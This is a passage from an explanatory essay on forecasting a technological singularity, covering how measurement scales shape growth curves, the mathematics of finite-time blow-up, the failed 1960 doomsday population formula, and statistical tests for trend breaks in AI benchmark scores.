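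A forecaster who accepts the reply has to find the level by studying effects. There are reasons to single out some levels. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly gives four estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce the working of a human brain, ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The estimates are open to dispute, but it is clear why matching one brain might matter. The billionfold threshold behind his date of 2045 has no such justification.

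The faster a quantity grows, the less an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date. If the right threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, an exponential needs another 3.3 doublings to reach it. At sixteen months per doubling, that delays the date by between four and five years. At the same rate, the hundredfold range in Kurzweil's brain estimates shifts the date by about nine years. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a tenfold error would move the date by 77 years. A rough threshold may therefore be good enough for a forecast about the price of computing, but it would ruin one about economic output.

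A forecaster must also put a number on the level. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Exponential Knee*, a web page that applies Kurzweil's idea to recent AI, dates the knee for language AI to December 2025, by which time, it claims, the practical effects "became undeniable". This is a claim about a level of impact, as in the Arpanet example, but the page doesn't specify which effects to measure or how large they had to be, so a judge couldn't use its threshold.

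When Kelly reposted his essay in 2026, a reader objected that the singularity was never about the rate of growth. In a phase transition, such as water coming to the boil, a quantity changes smoothly while the system's behaviour changes abruptly. Kelly agreed in the comments that he had conflated a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and said that a transition could come "any day now". This brings him close to Kurzweil's position. Water's boiling point is useful for forecasting because people have boiled water many times and know the temperature. Nobody has watched many societies acquire advanced AI, so the level at which a transition would occur is a guess.

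### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The shape of a growth curve for intelligence also depends on how we choose to measure intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. He sets this problem aside by assuming that an appropriate scale exists.

Chess shows how hard it is to choose a measure of progress. Players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo,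 while its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Researchers sometimes report that chess programs have improved only linearly, but Ord argues that they could equally well call the progress exponential.

Overall scores for AI have the same problem. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines more than forty benchmarks into one score for each model. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says that an audience sees "a bunch of lines going up", while he feels vertigo because he knows something about what underlies the graph. Both reactions could be reasonable, because a steady rise in the index could correspond to exponential growth in something people care about, such as the amount of work a model can do, or to hardly any growth in it.

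Many quantities, such as dollars, internet nodes and transistors, have natural units and can be counted, which is a good reason to prefer them in a forecast. But their effects may still depend more on proportional changes than on absolute ones. In a comment on Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay by the computer scientist Ed Felten, Kevin Kenny compared a clerk who takes a minute to make a ledger entry with a punched-card machine that takes a hundredth of a second. That difference is enormous, but adding the same hundred operations per second to a modern computer that performs billions would have no noticeable effect.

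Even super-exponential growth can become exponential or slower when the measure changes. The logarithm of a doubly exponential quantity grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows roughly linearly. Growth to infinity by a finite date is harder to remove, because if a quantity rises without limit as the date approaches, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, the other has one at the same time.

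Even that depends on the measure used. Suppose an AI system does 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a year. An engineer might instead record the average number of tasks it completes per failure.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

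The middle column changes linearly. The right-hand column is the hyperbola from the earlier table of growth curves, multiplied by ten, and it becomes infinite in year 5. Both columns describe the same machine, which by year 5 has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord uses a similar example, the mean time between failures, to illustrate what he calls a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how people measure something.

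Kurzweil borrows the term "singularity" from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the mathematics broke down at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that Schwarzschild's coordinates caused this breakdown, unlike the singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes. Kurzweil told Kelly that his metaphor refers to the event horizon. The comparison suits his argument fairly well, since crossing a horizon has serious consequences even though no physical quantity becomes infinite there.

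Ord's warning applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model that never failed, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon. Ord points out that such a model would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work METR tests, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to time horizons could therefore correctly predict when they would become infinite, but this would only be the date when models stop making errors on that type of task.

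### Where a special date can exist

A forecaster who wants a date with a definite meaning has four main options. The table describes them and what happens to each when someone replaces the quantity with its logarithm.

| Feature | What is special about the date | On a logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | The growth formula gives an infinite value | Same date |
| Trend break | The growth rate changes and stays changed | Same date |
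| Inflexion point | Absolute growth stops rising and starts to fall | No inflexion point on a logistic curve |
| Crossed level | The quantity passes a value chosen in advance | Same date, once the level is converted |

A finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a specific date, is closest to the popular picture of the Singularity. Felten notes that this would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and Ord works out further conditions for this kind of growth in AI. A forecaster would have to test the growth leading up to the date rather than the infinite value.

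A trend break is the nearest thing to a real corner in a growth curve. If a quantity doubles every two years until 2030 and every year afterwards, its log plot has a kink at 2030. An ordinary graph has the same kink, but it is harder to see because the line is already curved on either side. Rescaling the axes doesn't move it. In real data the kink is blurred, so finding it takes statistical tests, and the quantity must have grown at a steady rate beforehand. If someone fits two straight lines to an exponential on an ordinary graph, the second will always be steeper, for the same reason that the curve seems to have a knee.

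A logistic curve has a definite inflexion point only once the forecaster has chosen how to measure growth. Absolute growth peaks at the halfway point, but percentage growth slows from the start, so the curve has no inflexion point on a log plot. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also uses a logistic curve to give Kurzweil's knee a meaning, placing it roughly where the curve starts to fall below the exponential it once resembled.

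A crossed level is the only one of the four that a pure exponential can have. It remains under any change of scale that keeps the values in the same order, because 80 million nodes are more than 10 million on any such scale. Since an exponential eventually crosses every level, the forecast needs a deadline, and it depends on the growth continuing until then. Anyone who draws an exponential and predicts a bend has to either replace the bend with a level that matters or give up the pure exponential and explain what will change the growth rate.

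## Working out and checking a date at which growth becomes infinite

A growth curve that never slows down gives a forecaster a special date only if it reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does, or if the forecaster chooses a threshold for it to cross.

### Solving for the date

Models of this kind of growth usually start from the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a positive constant, and r describes how strongly A's size affects its growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises as A grows.

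To find out how long A takes to become infinite, collect the A terms on one side, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting value A₀ at time zero:

A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r) = (r − 1)·k·t

When r is above 1, A^(1−r) shrinks towards zero as A grows. Setting it to zero gives the waiting time, counted from the start:

t* = 1/((r − 1)·k·A₀^(r−1))

The expression k·A₀^(r−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the waiting time is 1 divided by (r − 1) times that rate. For a quantity that now grows at 2% a year, the formula gives these results:

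| r | Years until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 500 |
| 1.01 | 5,000 |
| 1 | Never |

The units of A cancel out, so this date does not depend on them. Unlike a knee, it also stays the same when the axes of the graph are rescaled.

The choice of how much growth counts as a singularity also affects the date much less under hyperbolic growth than under exponential growth. In the first row of the table, where growth is hyperbolic, A reaches ten times its starting value after 45 years, a hundred times after 49.5 and a thousand times after 49.95. Under steady exponential growth of 2% a year, the same levels take about 115, 230 and 345 years. Raising the threshold from ten times to a thousand times therefore delays the date by about five years under hyperbolic growth, compared with about 230 under exponential growth.

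In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence becoming infinite at a finite date. He argues for the strong definition on the grounds that people can't agree on a threshold, but a quantity that becomes infinite has passed all of them. This is true of that quantity but not necessarily of others, since a narrow measure such as the average time between errors can become infinite while other abilities lag behind.

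Kendiukhov's worked example shows how sensitive the date is to r. He uses processor speed as a stand-in for machine intelligence, assumes that it doubles every eighteen months, and supposes that humans are a hundred times ahead. AI then takes about ten years to catch up with its engineers and take over their job. When it does, r rises from 1 to 2, and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later. He offers the total of twelve years only as an illustration. If humans were a thousand times ahead, the date would be only five years later. But if r rose only to 1.1, the last stage would take about 22 years, and if the engineer's intelligence affected growth only logarithmically, A would never become infinite.

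Kendiukhov concedes that the current trend doesn't show which of these is right. For any value of r, some value of k reproduces today's growth rate. To estimate r, a forecaster has to see how the growth rate changed as the quantity grew, preferably over a very long period. Few quantities have a longer record than world population.

### The forecast for Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which begins with a reason to expect r to be above 1. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might become better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster.

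They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. This corresponds to an r of about 2.01. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is impressive for three constants and two thousand years. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The decimal does fall in the middle of November, but the choice of day was a joke. As Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

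Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the date was robust. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula fails that far back, because its assumption about communication no longer makes sense.

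The subtitle of "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Taken literally, this can't be wrong, because it assumes that the formula keeps working. But the paper is bolder about the nearer future. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, or roughly sixty years by its count of about a hundred generations since Christ. So it is fair to check the formula's results for the decades before 2020.

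### How the formula performed

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people. It also includes, as a simple alternative, an exponential curve that starts from the formula's 1958 population of 2.7 billion and keeps growing at the formula's 1958 rate of 1.44% a year.

| Year | Hyperbolic formula | Exponential from 1958 | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
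| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

The formula was about 12% too low in 1975 and about 12% too high in 2000. Both errors are larger than the typical error in the original fit, but the hyperbola was still more accurate than the exponential in both years. For 2020, it gave more than three times the actual population. Friday, 13 November 2026 has now passed, with somewhat more than eight billion people alive.

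The doomsday formula's failure was visible in growth rates well before it was visible in population totals. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until its date of infinite population, which comes to about 1.7% for 1968. The actual rate that year was higher, at 2.1%, according to Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 article by David Roodman. But that was the peak, and the rate has since fallen by half. The formula required growth above 2.1% by about 1980 and 14% by 2020, so anyone who compared growth rates could have rejected it in the 1980s. The totals were not decisive until around 2000, because the rapid growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve and it took decades to fall behind.

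The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. It relied on a loop in which more people produce better technology and better technology supports more people. The second half of the loop stopped working as countries grew richer and birth rates fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce the average family to just over two children. Yakovenko quotes a 2024 newspaper report that the worldwide fertility rate would soon drop below the level that keeps population constant, or might already have.

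Even with a better fit and high birth rates, the formula couldn't have lasted. It makes each doubling take about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. In 2020, nearly seven years before that date, the population would have had to double in about three and a half years, and people take far longer than that to grow up and have children. The number of children people can have in a year is limited, so the percentage growth rate is too, and a population growing at its maximum rate grows only exponentially.

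### Later fits and their dates

For a hyperbola with r equal to 2, the reciprocal 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Yakovenko estimated the date by extending this line to zero. He plotted 1/N from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a single hyperbola doesn't describe all of history. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then accelerated slowly. It followed the steep hyperbola only from about 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The line through the data from 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, so the original date described that trend to within about three years.

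After 2000 the points no longer fall on the line. Yakovenko therefore replaced the infinity with a population that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

His peak deserves much less trust than his straight line. He took a formula from physics that stops 1/N from reaching zero and makes the decline a near mirror image of the rise. The data run only to 2023 and contain no decline, so they can't show that the fall will be this steep, or that it will happen at all. The peak value may already be too low. His figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and if the population kept growing by about 75 million a year, it reached 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late, which he considers a tiny delay on the scale of human history, but that is a large allowance for a forecast that gives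 a date.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted hyperbolic models to several long records. The dates they got for infinite growth were often far from earlier estimates. Two of the records are lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, similar to the list behind Kurzweil's disputed chart.

| Record | Fitted by | Date |
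|---|---|---|
| World population, AD 1 to 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| World population, 1700 to 2000 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| World output, 700 to 2018 | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| 27 milestones, from the Milky Way to the internet | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |

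The last date had already passed when Bellina and colleagues published it. They conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate because the statistical error is so large. That is true of the milestones, but the narrow margins are a bigger problem. The population date of 2084 has a margin of seven months, yet it is 54 years later than Yakovenko's. Such a margin measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is right and the chosen period is the relevant one. It doesn't include the chance that either assumption is wrong. The fit is also weaker than the margin suggests. It implies that a world of eight billion people should add about 120 million a year, which Bellina and colleagues describe as in line with the actual average of 75 million.

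### Roodman's model of world output

Economic output might seem a better candidate than population, because birth rates don't limit how fast it can grow. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BCE and earlier. It then fits an equation with the same feedback as before, plus random shocks. The shocks let Roodman treat history as one outcome of a process that could have gone differently, for example if an epidemic had delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

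Roodman's preferred estimate of r is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes that the same feedback will operate forever and does not account for the possibility that this assumption is false.

Roodman doesn't believe the infinity either, and says it conflicts with the laws of physics. It is also hard to reconcile with recent history, since output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. But he thinks the steady growth is the greater puzzle. In economists' standard models, growth is constant only if the modeler assumes it. When people, capital and technology all feed back on one another, growth tends to speed up or collapse.

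Roodman suggests two ways to interpret the result. Output might rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI, or growth might destroy something it depends on and the economy might shrink. When he adds natural resources to the feedback, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into an implosion. The model's excellent fit to the past is therefore evidence that the world economy is unstable, but it is much weaker evidence about which way the economy will go, and weaker still about the date of 2047.

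Twelve thousand years of data can show that growth rates have tended to rise with the size of the economy, although the oldest figures are largely guesswork. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that constant growth isn't a law of nature. But the data can't show that the cause of the acceleration will continue, and in the case of population it stopped. Even if the cause does continue, the data may not determine the date. Yakovenko describes a 2001 study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date of infinite population. Each date gave a decent fit to the data up to 2000 with a slightly different exponent.

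### How AI could restore the feedback

Population growth stopped accelerating when extra wealth no longer led to extra people. AI could in principle repair the loop, because money can buy more computers and the AI systems that run on them could do research. Ord explains how recent economic models turn this into a value of r. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Two effects then reduce the benefit. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work, and ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed stock of computers, the result is

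r = 1 + λ − β

where λ is at most 1 and gets smaller as duplication gets worse, and β gets larger as ideas become harder to find. A singularity requires λ to be greater than β.

Suppose efficiency is growing at 50% a year when AI takes over the research, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Then r is 1.3 and the waiting time is under seven years. If β is 0.75, the waiting time is forty years, and if β is 0.85, there is no singularity. Researchers would have to measure λ and β very accurately to predict which outcome would occur.

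Even perfect measurements of λ and β would not be enough, because the equation dA/dt = k·A^r is itself an assumption. Ord therefore asks what happens if the speed of growth is some other function of A, which he writes as f(A). To climb from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise growth would stop before A became infinite.

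For powers of A, the blow-up condition holds whenever r is above 1, so all super-exponential growth of this form ends in a singularity. But if f(A) is A·log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, yet the integral is infinite, so A is finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, like the curve in Kurzweil's model. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. Kurzweil gave much the same justification in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

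The two kinds of growth can be nearly impossible to tell apart. If the speed of growth follows A·log(A) and A has reached a million, doubling A multiplies the speed by about 2.10, as it would under a power law with r = 1.07. With A growing at 20% a year, a forecaster who assumed the power law and put r = 1.07 into the formula for t* would get a date about seventy years away. That forecast would be wrong, because growth that follows A·log(A) does not become infinite at any date.

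### Counting rounds of improvement

Ord's second objection to the standard equation is that it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, a company designs an AI system, trains it and only then uses it to help build the next one. Each round takes time, called the generation time, and capability rises in steps.

If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A² and starts at 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1. If A instead grows in separate rounds, with A² added at the end of each, its first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. These numbers increase extremely fast, but each new one is the sum of two finite numbers, so no round produces an infinite one. If every round takes a year, A is finite in every year.

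Bellina and colleagues found the same thing in their model of milestones. The continuous version becomes infinite around 2058. When they calculated one milestone at a time, the next two fell in about 2045 and 2065, and nothing special happened in between.

Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The first condition means that the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. The table shows some simple cases in which the first round takes one year.

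| Length of each round, in years | Gain in each round | Does A become infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | A doubles | No, because the rounds take unlimited time |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | A doubles | No, because these fractions also add up to infinity |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | Yes, after two years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | No, because the gains add up to only 2 |

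Both conditions must be met. A grows enormously in the second row but never becomes infinite, whereas it does become infinite in the third row, where it gains only one unit per round. Most people who imagine an intelligence explosion probably think about how much smarter each system is than the last, but how quickly the next system arrives matters far more for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

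Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published a simple model of this in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

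Both of Ord's conditions hold, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed doesn't have to double each time for this to happen. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the first round takes 2 years, the second 6 months, the third about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite and there is no singularity. According to Kendiukhov, Moravec considered the assumptions that lead to a singularity too optimistic.

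The weak point in Solomonoff's model is its assumption that chip factories speed up whenever the designers do. Suppose that a new generation of chips can never take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but every later one takes a month, so growth becomes exponential and there is no date at which it becomes infinite. At the end of year four, when the original model gives infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast.

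### What the course of an intelligence explosion might look like

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some ways of improving AI, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but he expects them to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Research by AI could shorten all of these times, though probably not to nearly zero.

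He describes how growth might then proceed if each round improves A by a constant percentage. At first people do all the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally A approaches an upper limit and the curve turns out to be logistic. The limit might come from physics, the available training data or the design of the AI system, and it could be far below perfect intelligence.

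If this is right, a forecaster who fits a hyperbola during the super-exponential stage will get a good fit and a date for infinity, but A will still be finite on that date. The fit would describe a real acceleration and fail once the acceleration ended, much as the population formula did. Ord also points out that an explosion can be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, with no change in the basic shape of the curve.

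### Whether anyone could detect a singularity in advance

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a coming singularity unless the forecaster assumes a formula, because both of his tests depend on what happens all the way to infinity. Growth that looks too slow now could speed up later, and growth that looks explosive could reach a minimum generation time next year. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure always stays finite, although someone who knows only the power-law equation would call its growth hyperbolic.

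Ord would still treat an estimate of r above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity and an estimate below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at how far and how fast the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it. This is a good suggestion because generation time is measured in ordinary units, and a lower limit on it rules out a singularity whatever the shape of the growth curve. Similar reasoning about births would have refuted the 1960 population forecast when it appeared.

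Ord himself argues that a hyperbolic model can be useful even if growth never becomes infinite. People use exponential curves to describe the early growth of bacteria even though the bacteria will run out of food, and a hyperbola could be just as useful for the early part of an intelligence explosion. It might be accurate for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the growth happens close to the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

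The population record gives this reply some support. A forecaster in 1960 who used the doomsday formula to predict the population in 2000 would have come closer than one who assumed that growth would continue at the formula's 1958 rate. This is a fairly easy test, because an exponential fitted only to the postwar years would have started with a higher growth rate and might have done better than either. But the formula was useful for only about forty of the 69 years between its last data point and its singularity. It failed worst in the final years, which are the ones that matter for predicting when the singularity will happen.

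### A question about the approach to the date

"Will world output become infinite before 2048?" is a precise but poor question, because a forecaster can answer it with a probability of practically zero and learn nothing about whether growth is accelerating.

A better question tests whether the doublings are getting shorter at the rate the formula requires. With Roodman's r of 1.55, each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is nineteen years, so the next doubling should take thirteen and end in 2032. Under constant growth it would take another nineteen years and end in 2038. The question could be:

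*Will gross world product in 2032 be at least twice its 2019 level? The question resolves by the World Bank's figures for world output at constant prices and purchasing power parity, as they stand on December 31, 2033. If the World Bank no longer publishes the series, the question is void.*

A doubling by 2032 requires average growth of about 5.5% a year from 2019, compared with 3.7% in the previous nineteen years, and the world economy shrank in the pandemic year of 2020. Most forecasters would give this a low probability. Someone who expects growth to follow the hyperbola over the next few years should give it a much higher one, and the two could compare their Brier scores in 2034. A single slow doubling wouldn't refute Roodman's model, because it includes random shocks, but several in a row would be strong evidence against it. A fast doubling would support acceleration but wouldn't show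 that growth will become infinite, since A·log(A) growth or a temporary speed-up could produce the same result.

"The singularity will happen in year X" is a definite claim if it means that growth becomes infinite in that year, but forecasters should expect it to be false for any physical quantity. They can still forecast growth before that date and score the forecasts, for as long as the formula predicts more accurately than a simpler rule.

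## Detecting a change in the growth rate

Growth can speed up without heading for infinity. A trend break, where one steady growth rate replaces another, is a real bend that people can look for in data. Researchers claim to have found one in AI progress in 2024 and another, at a single company, in late 2025.

### How to test for a break

A forecaster first needs a measure, and a scale on which steady progress forms a straight line. For the METR time horizon, that means plotting the logarithm, because the horizon tends to double at regular intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need this step because of the way Epoch AI calculates it. The index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics problems, the chance that a model answers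 a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor, much as 400 Elo points multiply a chess player's odds by ten. A straight line on such an index therefore means that the odds of getting a given question right grow exponentially.

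The forecaster then fits one straight line to all the data, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can have the same slope, so a closer fit alone isn't evidence of a break. Trying twenty breakpoint dates and keeping the best one makes a false detection more likely, because each date is another chance to mistake a lucky run of scores for a change.

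To test for a change in the growth rate, a forecaster can hold back the later scores, fit one line with a break and one without to the earlier scores, and see which better predicts the scores held back. If the line with a break doesn't predict better, there may be no break to explain, so questions about its cause should wait until after this test. The same procedure works for slowdowns and for breaks in the history of economic output.

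### The break of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the score, t is the time in years and the other letters are constants.

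| Curve | Formula for y | How the score grows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | At one rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | At a rate that changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | At a rate that rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | At a rate that rises by the same amount each year |
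| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | At a rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | At a rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | To infinity at t₀ |

Reasoning models are models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024.

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the later scores. It then added one score at a time and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error in predicting the next six months of scores. It also removed parts of the data to check whether a different curve would perform best.

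On three of the four measures, the single line predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best across those three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

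This is good evidence that AI progress on these measures did not continue at its old rate. It is weaker evidence for a corner, because several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure. A forecaster can't tell from this record whether the rate changed once or is still rising, which illustrates Ord's point that measurements over a limited period don't show where growth will go. The success of the reasoning split also partly reflects hindsight. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had done well, and nobody could have used that curve in June 2024.

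The three measures are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI points out that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects easy to train for, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the slower rate depends on them. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

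Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but April is five months before the first one appeared. The one-off jump may explain the gap. Suppose scores follow a line with slope s₁ until September 2024, jump by J points, and then follow a steeper line with slope s₂. The two lines, when extended, cross J/(s₂ − s₁) years before the jump. Epoch AI puts the slopes at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the frontier since September 2024, so a jump of just over 3 points would move the crossing back to April. The date of a fitted break can therefore be several months away from the event that caused it.

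### Doubling times and the limits of a test

METR's figures show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the period a forecaster chooses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted a separate straight line to the logarithm of its time horizons for each of three starting years.

| Data from | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
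| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

METR's time horizon grew more than twice as fast in the shortest period as in the longest. Epoch AI found a much smaller increase in the horizon's growth rate, 40%, but compared different periods. A forecast that "the time horizon will grow twice as fast" could be right by one comparison and wrong by the other, so the question has to name both periods. The table doesn't establish a corner, because later starting dates would also give shorter doubling times if growth had sped up gradually since 2019.

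METR's measure also stops working when models become too good for it. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in METR's test would take a skilled person 30 hours. He estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of around 40 hours. Globaia notes that METR treats measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. So if the rate of progress had suddenly doubled in 2026, this test could have failed to show it until METR added longer tasks.

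### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic looked for a break in its own record in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model. Anthropic made its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare them directly with Epoch AI's. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

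1. Take each Anthropic model's best score under any settings.
2. Keep only the models that advanced the frontier by beating all earlier ones.
3. Choose one of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and fit one line up to it and another after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

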